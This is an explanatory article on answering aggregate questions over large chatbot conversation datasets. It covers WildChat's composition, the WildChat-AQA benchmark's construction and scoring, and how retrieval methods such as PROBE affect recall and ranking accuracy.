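# Answering aggregate questions over large collections of chatbot conversations

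## What an aggregate question asks, and why a summary is not an answer

An aggregate question is about a whole collection of texts, and no single text is enough to answer it. Examples are which subject comes up most often, and whether people raise it more than they did a year ago. Companies that run chatbots hold collections of millions of conversations between users and a large language model (the type of AI program that writes a chatbot's replies), and researchers have released a few smaller collections to the public. To answer an aggregate question about them, a system has to find the relevant conversations, decide what each one is about, and count. Language models can read the conversations, but the transcripts are long and numerous, so designers often replace each one with a summary of about a sentence. This sometimes helps, but sometimes the summary leaves out a detail needed to answer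 a later question.

*From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025) describes the task of answering aggregate questions over chatbot data. One of its examples is which topics concern Californians before an election. To answer this by counting, we could ask which topic users in California raised most in the week before the election.

### Ten conversations

Suppose the election falls on Tuesday 5 November, so the week before it runs from 29 October to 4 November. Suppose also that the collection consists of these ten invented conversations.

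| No. | Date | State | What the user wanted | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 October | California | Fix an error in a Python script | Programming |
| 2 | 22 October | California | Build a web page with a log-in form | Programming |
| 3 | 29 October | California | Reply to a landlord who has raised the rent | Housing |
| 4 | 30 October | Texas | Understand a database command | Programming |
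| 5 | 31 October | California | Choose between two bread recipes | Cooking |
| 6 | 1 November | California | Learn what a rent-control measure on the ballot would change | Housing |
| 7 | 2 November | New York | Speed up a sorting routine | Programming |
| 8 | 3 November | California | Turn a spreadsheet formula into code | Programming |
| 9 | 4 November | California | List the steps in an eviction case | Housing |
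| 10 | 8 November | Ohio | Find exercises for a sore knee | Health |

The date and the state are metadata, which the chatbot service recorded along with the conversation. The topic is an inferred attribute, meaning that a person or a model has to work it out from the text.

The system first filters by metadata. Conversations 1 and 2 are from California but too early, 4 and 7 are from the right week but other states, and 10 fails both conditions, which leaves 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The system then infers each remaining conversation's topic from its text and counts the conversations on each topic. Housing has three, cooking one and programming one, so the answer is housing. Without the filter, the system would wrongly answer "programming", which leads housing by five to three across all ten conversations.

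Most of the difficulty is in the topic column. Conversation 6 concerns both rent control and a ballot measure, so a reader could reasonably file it under politics. Conversation 9 could go under law. If both are relabeled this way, five topics tie with one conversation each and the question has no answer. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (Kang, 2025) illustrates the same problem with the example of a social scientist who wants articles "about" COVID-19. It is unclear whether an article on the economy that mentions the disease in passing should count. Some labels are plainly wrong (label errors), but others depend on how someone has defined the categories, and both kinds affect the total.

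### The general form

Write *C* for the collection. The support set *S* is every conversation in *C* that meets the question's conditions. For each candidate answer *v*, let

*n*(*v*) = the number of conversations in *S* that have attribute *v*.

The answer is the *v* with the largest *n*(*v*). In the example, *S* is {3, 5, 6, 8, 9} and *n*(housing) = 3. A conversation with two topics adds one to the count for each topic.

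Other aggregate questions are small variations on this one. "How many?" returns *n*(*v*) for a single *v*, and a ranking sorts the candidates by *n*(*v*). A trend needs a support set for each period and usually a share, *n*(*v*) divided by the size of *S*, because a busy month raises every count. Someone may also have to infer which conversations meet the condition. "Among conversations about housing, which state is most common?" uses the same columns as before with their roles exchanged, but it requires much more reading because no filter on date or place narrows the collection first.

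The formula counts conversations, but the question refers to users. One tenant having trouble with one landlord might well have written conversations 3, 6 and 9. If so, counting by user would give housing a count of one, the same as bread. The question's wording doesn't settle whether the asker wants a count of conversations or of users.

### Finding the support set

A model can read ten conversations in full. Models take in text as tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of a longer one, and each model has a context window, the most tokens it can take in at once. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 1,143 tokens per conversation in their collection of 182,330 conversations, or roughly 208 million tokens in total. None of the models they tested had a context window that large.

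The usual remedy is top-*k* retrieval. A program turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the question, ranks the texts by how close their embeddings are to the question's, and passes only the top *k* to the model. Recall is the fraction of the support set *S* that the search returns. If *S* has five members and the search returns two of them, recall is 0.4.

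In the example with *k* = 2, conversation 6 probably ranks first because both it and the question mention an election. The texts of 3 and 9 don't mention elections, and the word "California" may appear only in the metadata, so almost any conversation could rank second. If 3 does, the model gets two housing conversations and answers correctly by luck, but if 8 does, the two retrieved conversations produce a tie.

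*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (2025) states that top-*k* retrieval cannot fully address a question that needs more than *k* sources. Its example is finding the youngest candidate in a pile of CVs, which requires a system to look at every CV. Finding the most common topic is less demanding, because a random half of the support set would usually give the right answer if one topic had a wide lead. But the top *k* are nothing like a random sample. The ranking favours texts that resemble the question, so a tenant's letter to a landlord would rank low for a question about elections.

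### Neighbouring tasks

Answering aggregate questions overlaps with both summarising and database querying. *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025) distinguishes summaries of a single document from summaries of several, which have to select across sources and resolve conflicts between them. It also distinguishes general overviews from query-focused summaries, which meet a particular information need.

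Summarising one document takes the same judgement as labelling one conversation, since both require deciding what the text is mainly about, but it involves no comparison between conversations. Summarising several documents provides the breadth an aggregate question needs, but a prose summary can be acceptable without giving accurate numbers. For example, "Many users asked about renting" is a fair sentence whether three in five users did or three in ten.

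Query-focused summarising comes closer, because the output depends on the question. GraphRAG, the system in *From Local to Global* (2024), applies it to entire collections. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), a model first extracts people, things and relationships from the texts and joins them into a network. An algorithm then splits the network into communities, and the model summarises each one. To answer a question, such as what the collection's main themes are, the model draws on the relevant community summaries. *From Local to Global* reports large gains over ordinary retrieval in the comprehensiveness and diversity of answers. Those measures suit someone exploring unfamiliar material, but an answer to the California question would also score well on them if it discussed housing, cooking and programming thoughtfully without saying which ranked first.

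A database query has the opposite strengths. If the ten conversations were in a database with the topic column already filled in, one line of SQL (the standard language for such queries) would filter, group, count and return "housing". Translating a plain-English question into SQL is itself a well-studied problem. An aggregate question about conversations requires the same steps, but on a column that does not exist yet. A designer cannot add every possible column in advance, because the next question may be about the user's mood or whether the user mentioned a child.

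Filling in a column is also expensive. Kang reproduces a 2022 estimate that a query over Wikipedia costs $0.000026 if the fields already exist and about $300,000 if a commercial AI service has to read the text. The prices are old, and the same table lists $59 for a cheaper model on rented machines, but that is still about two million times the cost of the structured query.

*Database Reasoning Over Text* (Thorne, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to combine the two kinds of work. Its questions included counts, minimums and maximums over collections of 25 to 1,000 facts written as ordinary sentences. In its system, one component gathers small groups of relevant sentences, a language model turns each group into a machine-readable item, and ordinary code does the counting. On small collections, this system got 90% of answers right, compared with 85% for a model that received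 only the relevant facts and produced the answer directly. The improvement came from questions, such as counts, that need computation. (The paper uses "support set" more narrowly, for the few sentences behind a single item in the count, so one question has many support sets.) *Neural Databases* (2020), which introduced the design, tuned the gathering component for recall and left the model to discard irrelevant results. That makes sense for counting, because the model cannot count a conversation that the search missed.

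### Two uses of a summary

People use "summarising the conversations" for two different things, and much of the disagreement about whether it works comes from running them together.

One use of a summary is as the final product. A model reads the ten conversations and writes, "Users most often wanted help with code; some asked about renting, and others about food or health." This is accurate, but anyone who uses it to answer the California question will wrongly say "programming". A better-written summary would have the same problem, because the model wrote it without being told which state or week would matter. Ten separate summaries, one per conversation, don't answer the question either, because nobody has filtered or counted them. Used this way, a summary cannot answer an aggregate question, though it can report the answer ("housing led, with three of the five") once a separate step has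 done the counting.

To answer this question in advance, a summary would have to include a ranking of topics for every state in every week, which is 2,600 rankings for a year of data from fifty states. Conventional databases store precomputed tables of this sort to speed up later queries, but Kang judges the approach broadly inapplicable to unstructured data because the information needed for a query is not available ahead of time. A table of topics by state and week can be built once someone has labelled the topics, but it would be no use for a question about mood.

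In the other use, the summary is an intermediate record. Conversation 3 becomes "Tenant drafts a reply to a landlord about a rent increase", with the date and state still attached, and a model or a program filters, labels and counts these records instead of the transcripts. The summaries that Zhang and colleagues made average 21.5 tokens, about a fiftieth of the transcript, so about fifty times as many conversations fit in the same context window. However, anything the summary omits is unavailable at the later steps. If the tenant was furious, the record above would still allow a correct count of topics, but a count of angry users would be one too low.

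Whether intermediate summaries do more good than harm is an empirical matter that depends on the question, the summariser's instructions, and how well the counting model handles long, noisy transcripts. Zhang and colleagues' models did better with summaries than with transcripts, which is some evidence that summaries can do more good than harm, at least for questions about topics and keywords.

### The public collections

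Most research of this kind outside the companies relies on two collections. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one of them, WildChat, by putting two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host machine-learning demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them free and without an account after agreeing, on two successive screens, that the researchers might collect and publish the conversation. The released version has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Each includes the time, the country and state, browser details, and a scrambled form of the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). WildChat can therefore be used to answer the California question, though "in California" means that a lookup service placed the IP address there.

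It is less useful for counting people. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of users in a later, larger version have only one conversation. But an address doesn't reliably identify a person, because one person may use several addresses or share one with others.

Zhao and colleagues expect that most users of these chatbots had ties to the IT world, that links posted on Reddit brought in particular communities, and that anonymity attracted conversations people would avoid on a site with registration. AI2, the research institute that hosts the project's website, describes the data as tilted towards technology and gives coding as the example. But in the paper's own sample of 1,000 English conversations, 6.7% were about coding and 61.9% were creative writing or help with writing.

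*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compares WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of a mainstream product, Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users of each service, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Relative to Copilot, WildChat overrepresents both. Even its occasional users behave like Copilot's heaviest users, and it has few people who just look up a fact or plan a trip now and then. The answer to "Which topic do users raise most?" can therefore easily differ between WildChat and the population at large.

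The larger version, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025 and has further problems for counting. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the public release holds 3.20 million conversations because its makers removed 1.54 million as toxic, about a third of the total. A count of sexual or violent topics in it therefore mostly reflects the filter. The same paper removed duplicates and everything already in the earlier release, which left 1,016,665 English conversations, then discarded 768,835 of those in a screen for frequently repeated runs of seven words. Hicke and Tomlinson traced huge late spikes in traffic to identical templates for jobs such as translation, of the kind a program sends, and left out everything from September 2024 onwards. Without that cut, an answer about trending topics in 2025 could describe one program's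 automated requests.

The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains a million conversations with 25 models, gathered between April and August 2023 from its makers' free website. The site offered a demonstration of the Vicuna model and the Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two models. Users consented by accepting the terms of use. According to its makers, most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions for that reason. Each record has an identifier, the model's name, the text, a detected language and the output of a moderation tool. The records don't include a date or place, so nobody can use them to answer the California question.

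Reweighting the conversations, for example by giving less weight to programming until the mix looks ordinary, may not correct for all this. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to tell WildChat conversations from LMSYS ones using only the users' messages. It was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they selected subsets that matched in topic, what users wanted done, how users followed up, and length, accuracy fell only to 74.9%. Most of what separates the two groups of users lies outside the categories that an analyst would think to adjust for. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes WildChat as unrepresentative but likely the best public dataset available.

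## WildChat-AQA: a test built from 182,330 conversations

Grading an answer to an aggregate question requires knowing the correct answer, and WildChat as released has no topic column to count from. To add one, Zhang and colleagues had language models label every conversation, then stored the labels in a database with the date, country and user. They ran queries over the database and used each result as a correct answer, while another model turned the query into a question in English. These questions make up WildChat-AQA (short for "aggregative question answering"), a benchmark, or fixed set of questions for comparing systems. A system being tested gets the conversations and the question but has to work out the topics itself.

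### Choosing the conversations

Zhang and colleagues started from a version of WildChat with about 990,000 conversations and removed near-duplicates, which left about 520,000. They used MinHash, which cuts each text into short overlapping pieces, computes a compact fingerprint from them, and compares the fingerprints.

The benchmark was built after removing duplicates, so its most common topic is the most common among distinct conversations, which may differ from the most common among everything people sent. For example, Zhao and colleagues found one jailbreak prompt (text meant to trick a chatbot into writing something it normally refuses to) 3,903 times in WildChat, from 211 users, and the filter probably removed many of these copies.

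The researchers then dropped every conversation longer than 4,096 tokens and every user with fewer than ten sessions, which excluded people who tried the chatbot only once or twice. They identified each user by a combination of scrambled IP address and browser details, and assigned an invented name such as "toughcue8". About 220,000 conversations were left. If they counted the ten sessions after the earlier cuts, those conversations come from at most 22,000 users, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted 204,736 IP addresses in WildChat.

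Most long conversations are too. By Zhao and colleagues' averages, a message and its reply total about 740 tokens, so a conversation of ten average exchanges would be well over the limit. Only 3.7% of WildChat conversations are longer than ten exchanges, but users are most likely to change subject or mood partway through these.

### Labelling them

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a summary of at most 30 words about what the user wanted in each remaining conversation. It also listed keywords, such as the names of people, places, companies, artworks and programming languages.

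The researchers had no ready-made list of topics, so they adapted a method from *TnT-LLM* (Wan, Safavi and colleagues, 2024), in which a model drafts categories from samples of the text and then labels every text with them. A program sorted the summaries into 500 clusters by similarity, so that each sample would cover a wide range of subjects. GPT-4o read 500 summaries and proposed categories. In each later round, it read another batch, scored its current list out of 100 and revised it, stopping after ten rounds or when the score stopped improving. The researchers resolved the remaining overlaps by hand, which left 28 topics. GPT-4o then assigned each conversation to at most three of them, using both the transcript and the summary.

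Subtopics were harder, and the researchers used stronger models for them. Within each topic, GPT-4o wrote a new one-sentence summary of every conversation, focused on that topic. OpenAI's o1 then drafted three lists of subtopics, and the smaller o3-mini tested each list on a sample of up to 1,000 conversations. The researchers kept the list with the best total of two scores, one for how few conversations fitted no subtopic and one for how clearly o3-mini's results favoured one subtopic over the others. This gave 455 subtopics in all.

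After the labelling, o3-mini reread the conversations to check the labels, and the researchers deleted those left without a valid topic or subtopic. This removed roughly one conversation in six, reducing the collection from about 220,000 to 182,330. Deleting them is reasonable for a benchmark, but an analyst counting last month's conversations would have to account for the ones that didn't fit the scheme.

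Some subtopics were still very large, such as "Programming", with 17,413 conversations. To allow more specific questions, o3-mini grouped the keywords under named works, public figures and programming languages, so that Pokémon games and characters all count as "Pokémon". Simple text-matching rules then merged leftover variants such as "Pokemon" without the accent. There are 14,482 keyword categories.

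The choice of categories determines which answers a count can give. In the ten invented conversations of the previous section, the answer was housing, but housing is not one of the 28 topics. "Real Estate & Tenancy", a subtopic of "Home and Household", has 13 conversations in the entire collection. Fan fiction appears twice, as "Fanfiction & Universe Crossovers" under creative writing (20,323 conversations) and as "Fanfiction & Crossovers" under entertainment (25,629). Someone counting the fan fiction in WildChat could defend either number.

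### Turning queries into questions

Each question asks for one attribute, called the target, and has up to three conditions. The researchers listed the possible combinations of conditions and target and picked 73 that made sense in ordinary language. For each combination, a program tried values from the database. It kept a query only if at least 50 conversations met the conditions, or at least 10 if the query named a user. The three most frequent answers also had to make up at least 15% of all occurrences, which excludes queries whose answers are all about equally common. Among the remaining queries, the program favoured those with lopsided results and limited how often the same answer could come first.

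GPT-4.1 then rewrote each query as a question in English. A query with the conditions "Canada" and "week of 1 May 2023" and the target "topic" would become something like "Which topics did users in Canada raise most in the week of 1 May 2023?" The benchmark has 34 questions of this type. They are the closest it has to the California question, because it records only the user's country, not the state.

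The process produced 6,177 questions. As a last check, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini answer each one with and without the supporting conversations. They removed 150 questions on which its score stayed close to chance and didn't improve with the conversations. This filter could slightly favour o4-mini, which is also one of the models they tested, but it removed only 2.4% of the questions.

Of the 6,027 remaining questions, 3 have no conditions (the most common topic, country and language overall), 828 have one, 2,349 have two and 2,847 have three. They divide by target as follows:

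| Target | Questions | One type, in plain words | Questions of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1,941 | Which users in a given country wrote most about a given subtopic? | 287 |
| Keyword | 1,516 | Which works, people or programming languages come up most with a given user? | 370 |
| Subtopic | 1,090 | Within a given topic, which subtopics does a given user raise most? | 199 |
| Week | 889 | In which weeks did a given user write most about a given topic? | 114 |
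| Topic | 312 | Which topics did users in a given country raise most in a given week? | 34 |
| Country | 182 | Where did most conversations on a given topic in a given week come from? | 60 |
| Language | 97 | Which languages does a given user write in most? | 60 |

The benchmark has 1,941 questions that ask for a user and another 2,292 that name one or more users in the conditions, so 70% of it is about particular people. Only the other 30% is about groups, although Zhang and colleagues motivate the task with collective concerns and social trends. Finding out which programming languages the user toughcue8 uses does involve counting over many conversations, but it is much easier than answering a question about a group, because one exact match on the username finds the whole support set.

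Support sets range from about 10 tokens to about 10⁸, according to Zhang and colleagues. A question without conditions requires the whole collection, which is the top of that range. The 10-token figure is hard to reconcile with the minimum of ten conversations, which at average length come to about 11,000 tokens, so it may just be where the axis of their chart begins. Fifty average conversations come to about 57,000 tokens, which many current models can take in at once, so the context window is not the obstacle for the smaller support sets.

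### Scoring a ranked list

A system is given ten candidate answers to rank, rather than writing its own. The candidates are the ten most frequent values in the support set. If there are fewer than ten, random values of the same kind fill the remaining places.

The score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard measure for search engines. Each candidate is worth a certain gain, and the gain counts for less the further down the list the system places it. If *g*ᵢ is the gain of the candidate in position *i*, then

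DCG@*k* = *g*₁/log₂(2) + *g*₂/log₂(3) + … + *g*ₖ/log₂(*k* + 1)

NDCG@*k* = DCG@*k* ÷ (DCG@*k* of the best possible order)

A perfect order therefore scores 1. Zhang and colleagues don't define the gains, so the example below uses the natural choice, *n*(*v*), which is the number of supporting conversations with that value.

Suppose the ten candidates have counts of 40, 20, 10, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0, and a model swaps the first two but gets the rest right. At the first position it scores 20 out of a possible 40, so NDCG@1 is 0.5. Over the first three positions it scores 20 + 40/1.585 + 10/2 = 50.2, and the best possible score is 40 + 20/1.585 + 10/2 = 57.6, so NDCG@3 is 0.87.

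The same numbers show why random ordering scores well above zero. A random candidate in first place has an average count of 10, a quarter of the leader's 40, so the expected NDCG@1 is 0.25. Zhang and colleagues report a random baseline of 0.2501, which suggests that their average candidate's count is also about a quarter of the highest. If only one of the ten candidates had a nonzero count, the expected NDCG@1 would be 0.1. Over all ten positions, random ordering scores 0.62 because every candidate is in the list and the order affects only how much each count is discounted.

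A model can therefore score an NDCG@1 of 0.75 while being right less than three-quarters of the time, if its wrong answers are good runners-up. This leniency is useful when the counts are uncertain, since choosing a topic with 39 conversations over one with 40 barely lowers the score. Guessing from general knowledge doesn't help much, as o4-mini scored 0.31 without seeing any conversations. Most results come from a single run, according to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* published with the paper (Zhang, Kim and Deng, 2025), so small gaps between systems call for some caution.

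### How well people agree on the labels

The correct answers are only as good as the labels behind them. To check these, people labelled 100 sampled conversations by topic and another 100 by subtopic. All of them were authors of the paper. The researchers then compared the labels one category at a time using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

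Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.581 for topics and 0.576 for subtopics between two people. It was slightly higher between a person and the model, at 0.617 and 0.609.

If two people each assign a topic to 10% of conversations, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, mostly on conversations that neither assigns to it. In this example, a kappa of 0.58 means that they agree about 92% of the time, but that of every ten conversations one person assigns to the topic, the other assigns only about six to it.

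So the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But the "correct" answer to a question is the count one reasonable labeller would get, and another could get a different count. A careful person who read every supporting conversation would probably score below 1, though we don't know how far below, because Zhang and colleagues report no human score on the questions.

How much this matters for a ranking depends on the kind of disagreement. If a topic gains about as many conversations as it loses, its total hardly changes, and a lead of 40 to 20 would hold despite many such disagreements. Disagreements that all go one way affect a ranking more. The researchers told GPT-4o to add the topic "Entertainment, Games, and Media" whenever the main characters or plot came from a known work and the conversation had fewer than three other topics. The topic got 47,747 conversations,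 26% of the collection and second only to creative writing with 39%. A system under test hasn't seen this instruction, so it might file a Pokémon story under fiction alone and get a much smaller total for entertainment.

The check also covered only 100 conversations, too few to evaluate most of the 455 subtopics, some of which have only two or three conversations in the whole collection. Zhang and colleagues report no check of the keyword categories, although 2,602 questions (43%) use a keyword as a condition or as the target. They treat the language column as metadata, but software predicts it from the text. The software labels 1,239 conversations as Latin, more than the 863 it labels as Arabic, and most of the Latin labels are probably wrong.

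### Rankings without totals

No question in WildChat-AQA has a number as its answer. Suppose the true counts for three topics are 400, 200 and 100, and a system finds a tenth of the conversations on each topic. It counts 40, 20 and 10, so it ranks the topics correctly and scores 1. If it were asked how many conversations were about the first topic, it would answer 40, a tenth of the true count. A good score is therefore evidence that a system can tell which answer is most common, but it is little help to someone who needs to know whether a problem affects 2% of conversations or 20%.

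The benchmark also doesn't test trends, for a similar reason. Its questions about weeks are about when something was most common, and a steady rise could have the same top week as a single spike. It has no attribute for mood or opinion either. Zhang and colleagues introduce the task with examples that include how users' attitudes toward AI changed over a month, but the benchmark has no question like that. Its inferred attributes are all about subject matter, which a 30-word summary is likely to preserve, so the design may favour systems that use summaries.

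Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions can sound templated. I suspect the neatness of the conditions matters more than the wording.

 

Every condition in a WildChat-AQA question is a database field, so every question has a definite answer. A product manager might instead ask whether people are still annoyed about the last update, without specifying who counts as annoyed or since when. The database counts conversations rather than people, and every user in the collection had at least ten sessions, so the 50 conversations behind a question about a whole country could come from five people.

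Because every question began as a database query, the researchers know exactly which conversations belong to its support set. They can measure how much of the set a search finds. They can also skip the search and give a model conversations from the set directly (an oracle context), which lets them distinguish errors in finding conversations from errors in counting them.

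## Finding enough conversations: ordinary retrieval and PROBE

Top-*k* retrieval passes the same number of conversations to the model whether ten or ten thousand meet the question's conditions. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, call this a fixed budget: the search returns *k* pieces of text whether the question needs one cell of a table or forty pages. With a support set *S*, the budget puts a ceiling on recall:

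recall ≤ *k* ÷ (number of conversations in *S*)

If *S* has 5,000 conversations and the search returns 200, recall is at most 4%. Some support sets in WildChat-AQA are far larger. A question about the most common topics in English has a support set of 124,646 conversations, so a search that returns 500 finds at most 0.4% of them.

Most of the benchmark's support sets are small, though, because so many of its questions name a user. When Zhang and colleagues gave a model up to 500 conversations taken directly from the support set, average recall was 0.84, and with up to 200 it was 0.75. No search could beat those averages on this benchmark with the same *k*. In a company's collection of millions of conversations, the highest possible recall would usually be much lower.

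### What a random sample can do

A ranking depends on shares, and a small random sample can estimate a share quite well. Suppose a fraction *p* of the support set is about housing, and someone draws *n* conversations from the set at random. The share in the sample varies from draw to draw, with a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from *p*) of

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 200, the standard error is 0.035, so the sample's share would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true share.

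*LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics* (Hui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of margin in a system that labels texts batch by batch and shows a running estimate. The system also corrects for the size of the collection, but with 200 conversations out of 5,000 the correction only narrows the margin from 6.8 points to 6.7. A random sample of 200 is almost as informative about five million conversations as about five thousand, although its recall is a thousand times lower for the larger collection.

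Whether 7 points is good enough depends on how close the topics' shares are. If housing has 40% and the runner-up 20%, a random sample of 200 will almost never put them in the wrong order. If the runner-up has 35%, it will outnumber housing in about one sample in five. A topic with a 2% share would usually have between one and eight conversations in the sample, too few to distinguish it reliably from a topic with 3%.

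Random sampling can also estimate totals. *UQE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to judge whether each sampled row of a database meets a condition such as "the review is positive", then multiplies the share that does by the number of rows. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many draws. Rows can have different chances of selection, as long as those chances are known. If the system picks conversations from one group at ten times the rate of the rest, it can give each of them a tenth of the weight. Reweighting can't correct a top-*k* list, because conversations ranked below position *k* had no chance of selection.

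But sampling from the support set requires knowing which conversations are in it, and a database can't pick them out if the condition is an inferred attribute such as the topic. Medicine makes up 2.6% of WildChat-AQA, so a random sample of 200 conversations from the entire collection would include about five medical ones, too few to rank kinds of medical question. To deal with this, both Dai and colleagues and Hui and colleagues cluster the texts by similarity and sample from the clusters. Hui and colleagues' system draws a first sample from every cluster, then prioritises the clusters where the most texts met the condition. On collections such as product reviews, it came within 1% of the correct labels in less than 4% of the time needed to process everything.

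### Why the top results are a biased sample

A ranking by similarity leaves out relevant conversations that don't resemble the question, like the tenant's letter in the California example, and this can skew the answer. If the question is which medical subjects users in Canada raise most, the medical conversations that mention Canada may well be about its health system, while someone in Toronto with a sore knee has no reason to name the country. The top 200 conversations would therefore overstate interest in health systems and understate interest in complaints like knee pain.

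Raising *k* doesn't reduce this bias much. Going from 200 to 800 would halve the margin of error of a random sample, but the bias shrinks only as *k* gets large enough to include conversations that don't resemble the question.

Usernames are even worse, because WildChat-AQA's invented usernames don't appear in anything the users wrote. A search for the programming languages used by toughcue8 will return any user's conversations about programming languages. The model then answers a different question from the one asked, and may sound confident when it does.

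Searches of other collections also miss many relevant documents. *QO-Bench* (2026) measured the share of relevant articles that a search found over 785 questions as *k* rose from 10 to 200. Each doubling of *k* added about the same amount of coverage, and at 200 the search still missed nearly half of the relevant articles. For questions about the overlap between two sets, it found only 24.9%. This search was better than a plain one because it combined several methods and re-ranked the results.

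A much smaller case study, *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), searched one person's history on the messaging app LINE. Recall in the top five results was 0.79 for questions about a named person or thing and 0.35 for aggregate questions. The 0.35 is a rough estimate because it comes from only 17 questions, but for eight of them the top five results contained none of the main evidence.

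### How PROBE searches

Zhang and colleagues designed PROBE (Probing Retrieval Of Broad Evidence), a search method for aggregate questions. It runs many searches instead of one and adds exact filters.

For the Canadian question, a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, would turn the question into a set of short, varied queries, perhaps "knee pain treatment", "side effects of a medicine", "is this vaccine safe" and "diet for diabetes". It would also write strict conditions to exclude conversations clearly unrelated to the question, in this case any from outside Canada. The system would then run each query separately with these conditions, merge the ranked results by similarity score and keep the top *k*.

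When a conversation turns up in several lists, PROBE keeps its highest score, so it only has to resemble one query to rank well. Suppose a conversation about ibuprofen scores 0.22 on the knee query, 0.58 on side effects and 0.15 on vaccines. PROBE gives it 0.58. Averaging would give it 0.32 and rank it below a vaguely medical conversation that scores 0.35 on all three, even though the ibuprofen conversation matches one of the queries much more clearly.

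This removes some of the bias. The person in Toronto now has a good chance of turning up, because the country comes from the metadata and there is a query about knees. But the top *k* is still not a random sample. Conversations on a subject that GPT-4.1 mini wrote no query for are retrieved only if they resemble another query, and a query whose matches all happen to score highly can fill more than its share of the top *k*.

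### Most of the gain comes from the filters

The researchers compared the two methods on about 600 questions, a tenth of the benchmark, with the same mix of conditions and targets. Ordinary retrieval used the same embedding model as PROBE but searched with the question itself and no filters. With 500 results, its recall was 0.21, and PROBE's was 0.58.

They then kept PROBE's filters but searched with the original question instead of the generated queries, and recall was 0.53. So adding filters to ordinary retrieval accounts for 0.32 of the improvement, and the generated queries for the other 0.05. Another variant, labelled "filter only", reached 0.40. If that means filtering with no similarity search, filtering alone finds nearly twice as many of the relevant conversations as ordinary retrieval does.

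This makes sense because 5,247 of the 6,027 questions (87%) have at least one condition on the user, week, country or language, all of which the database stores. In 1,275 of them, every condition is of this kind, so correct filters select the entire support set, and anyone with a database can get the "oracle" context. For these questions, the similarity search only affects which conversations are dropped when the set has more than *k* members.

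The ordinary retrieval is therefore a rather weak baseline. Filtering by date or user before searching is standard in search software, and an engineer who knew the questions would probably use it. The 0.05 gain from the extra queries is a better guide to what PROBE would add to a system that already filters. The extra queries could help more on questions whose conditions must all be inferred from the text, but the paper doesn't break recall down by question type.

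### Failing to find and failing to count

Higher recall led to better answers. The table shows NDCG@1, the score for the model's first choice, for models reading raw conversations. The models are Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 in two sizes (8 and 32 billion parameters), and two from OpenAI. The oracle column covers the subset of about 600 questions, and the other two columns cover the whole benchmark.

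| Model | Ordinary retrieval | PROBE | Oracle context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| o4-mini | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

For comparison, random ordering scores 0.25, and o4-mini scored 0.31 with no conversations to read. Ordinary retrieval improved on that guess by 0.16 and PROBE by 0.40. (Every model did better still when it read summaries, which is the subject of the next section.)

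The oracle column shows how much of o4-mini's loss came from search. With ordinary retrieval, o4-mini fell 0.53 short of a perfect score. Giving it the right conversations recovered 0.33 of that, so most of the loss came from failing to find them. With PROBE, it fell 0.29 short, and giving it the right conversations recovered only 0.09. Once a system has decent filters, most of the remaining loss has causes other than search.

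The last 0.20 is best read as an upper limit on how much o4-mini lost by misreading or miscounting. The oracle context leaves out part of the largest support sets, and even a perfect count could differ from the answer key because the topic labels behind the key are uncertain.

Gemma's results are the clearest sign of a model that can't use the context it gets, because its results were barely better with the oracle context than with PROBE. With PROBE, Gemma also read only about 6,400 tokens per question, compared with about 50,000 for o4-mini, so some of the gap between their results comes from the difference in how much evidence they read.

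*QO-Bench* reports a more extreme case, in which a model given all the relevant articles recovered about 78% of the answers to questions that only required filtering, but about 4% for questions about the overlap between two sets. Better search would therefore barely help with overlap questions.

### How a recall of 0.14 can score 0.69

The researchers also ran o4-mini with different numbers of conversations, this time using summaries. Each cell in this table gives recall, then NDCG@5, which scores the first five places in the ranking.

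| Conversations | Ordinary retrieval | PROBE | Oracle context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.04 / 0.59 | 0.23 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.07 / 0.63 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.14 / 0.69 | 0.50 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.89 |
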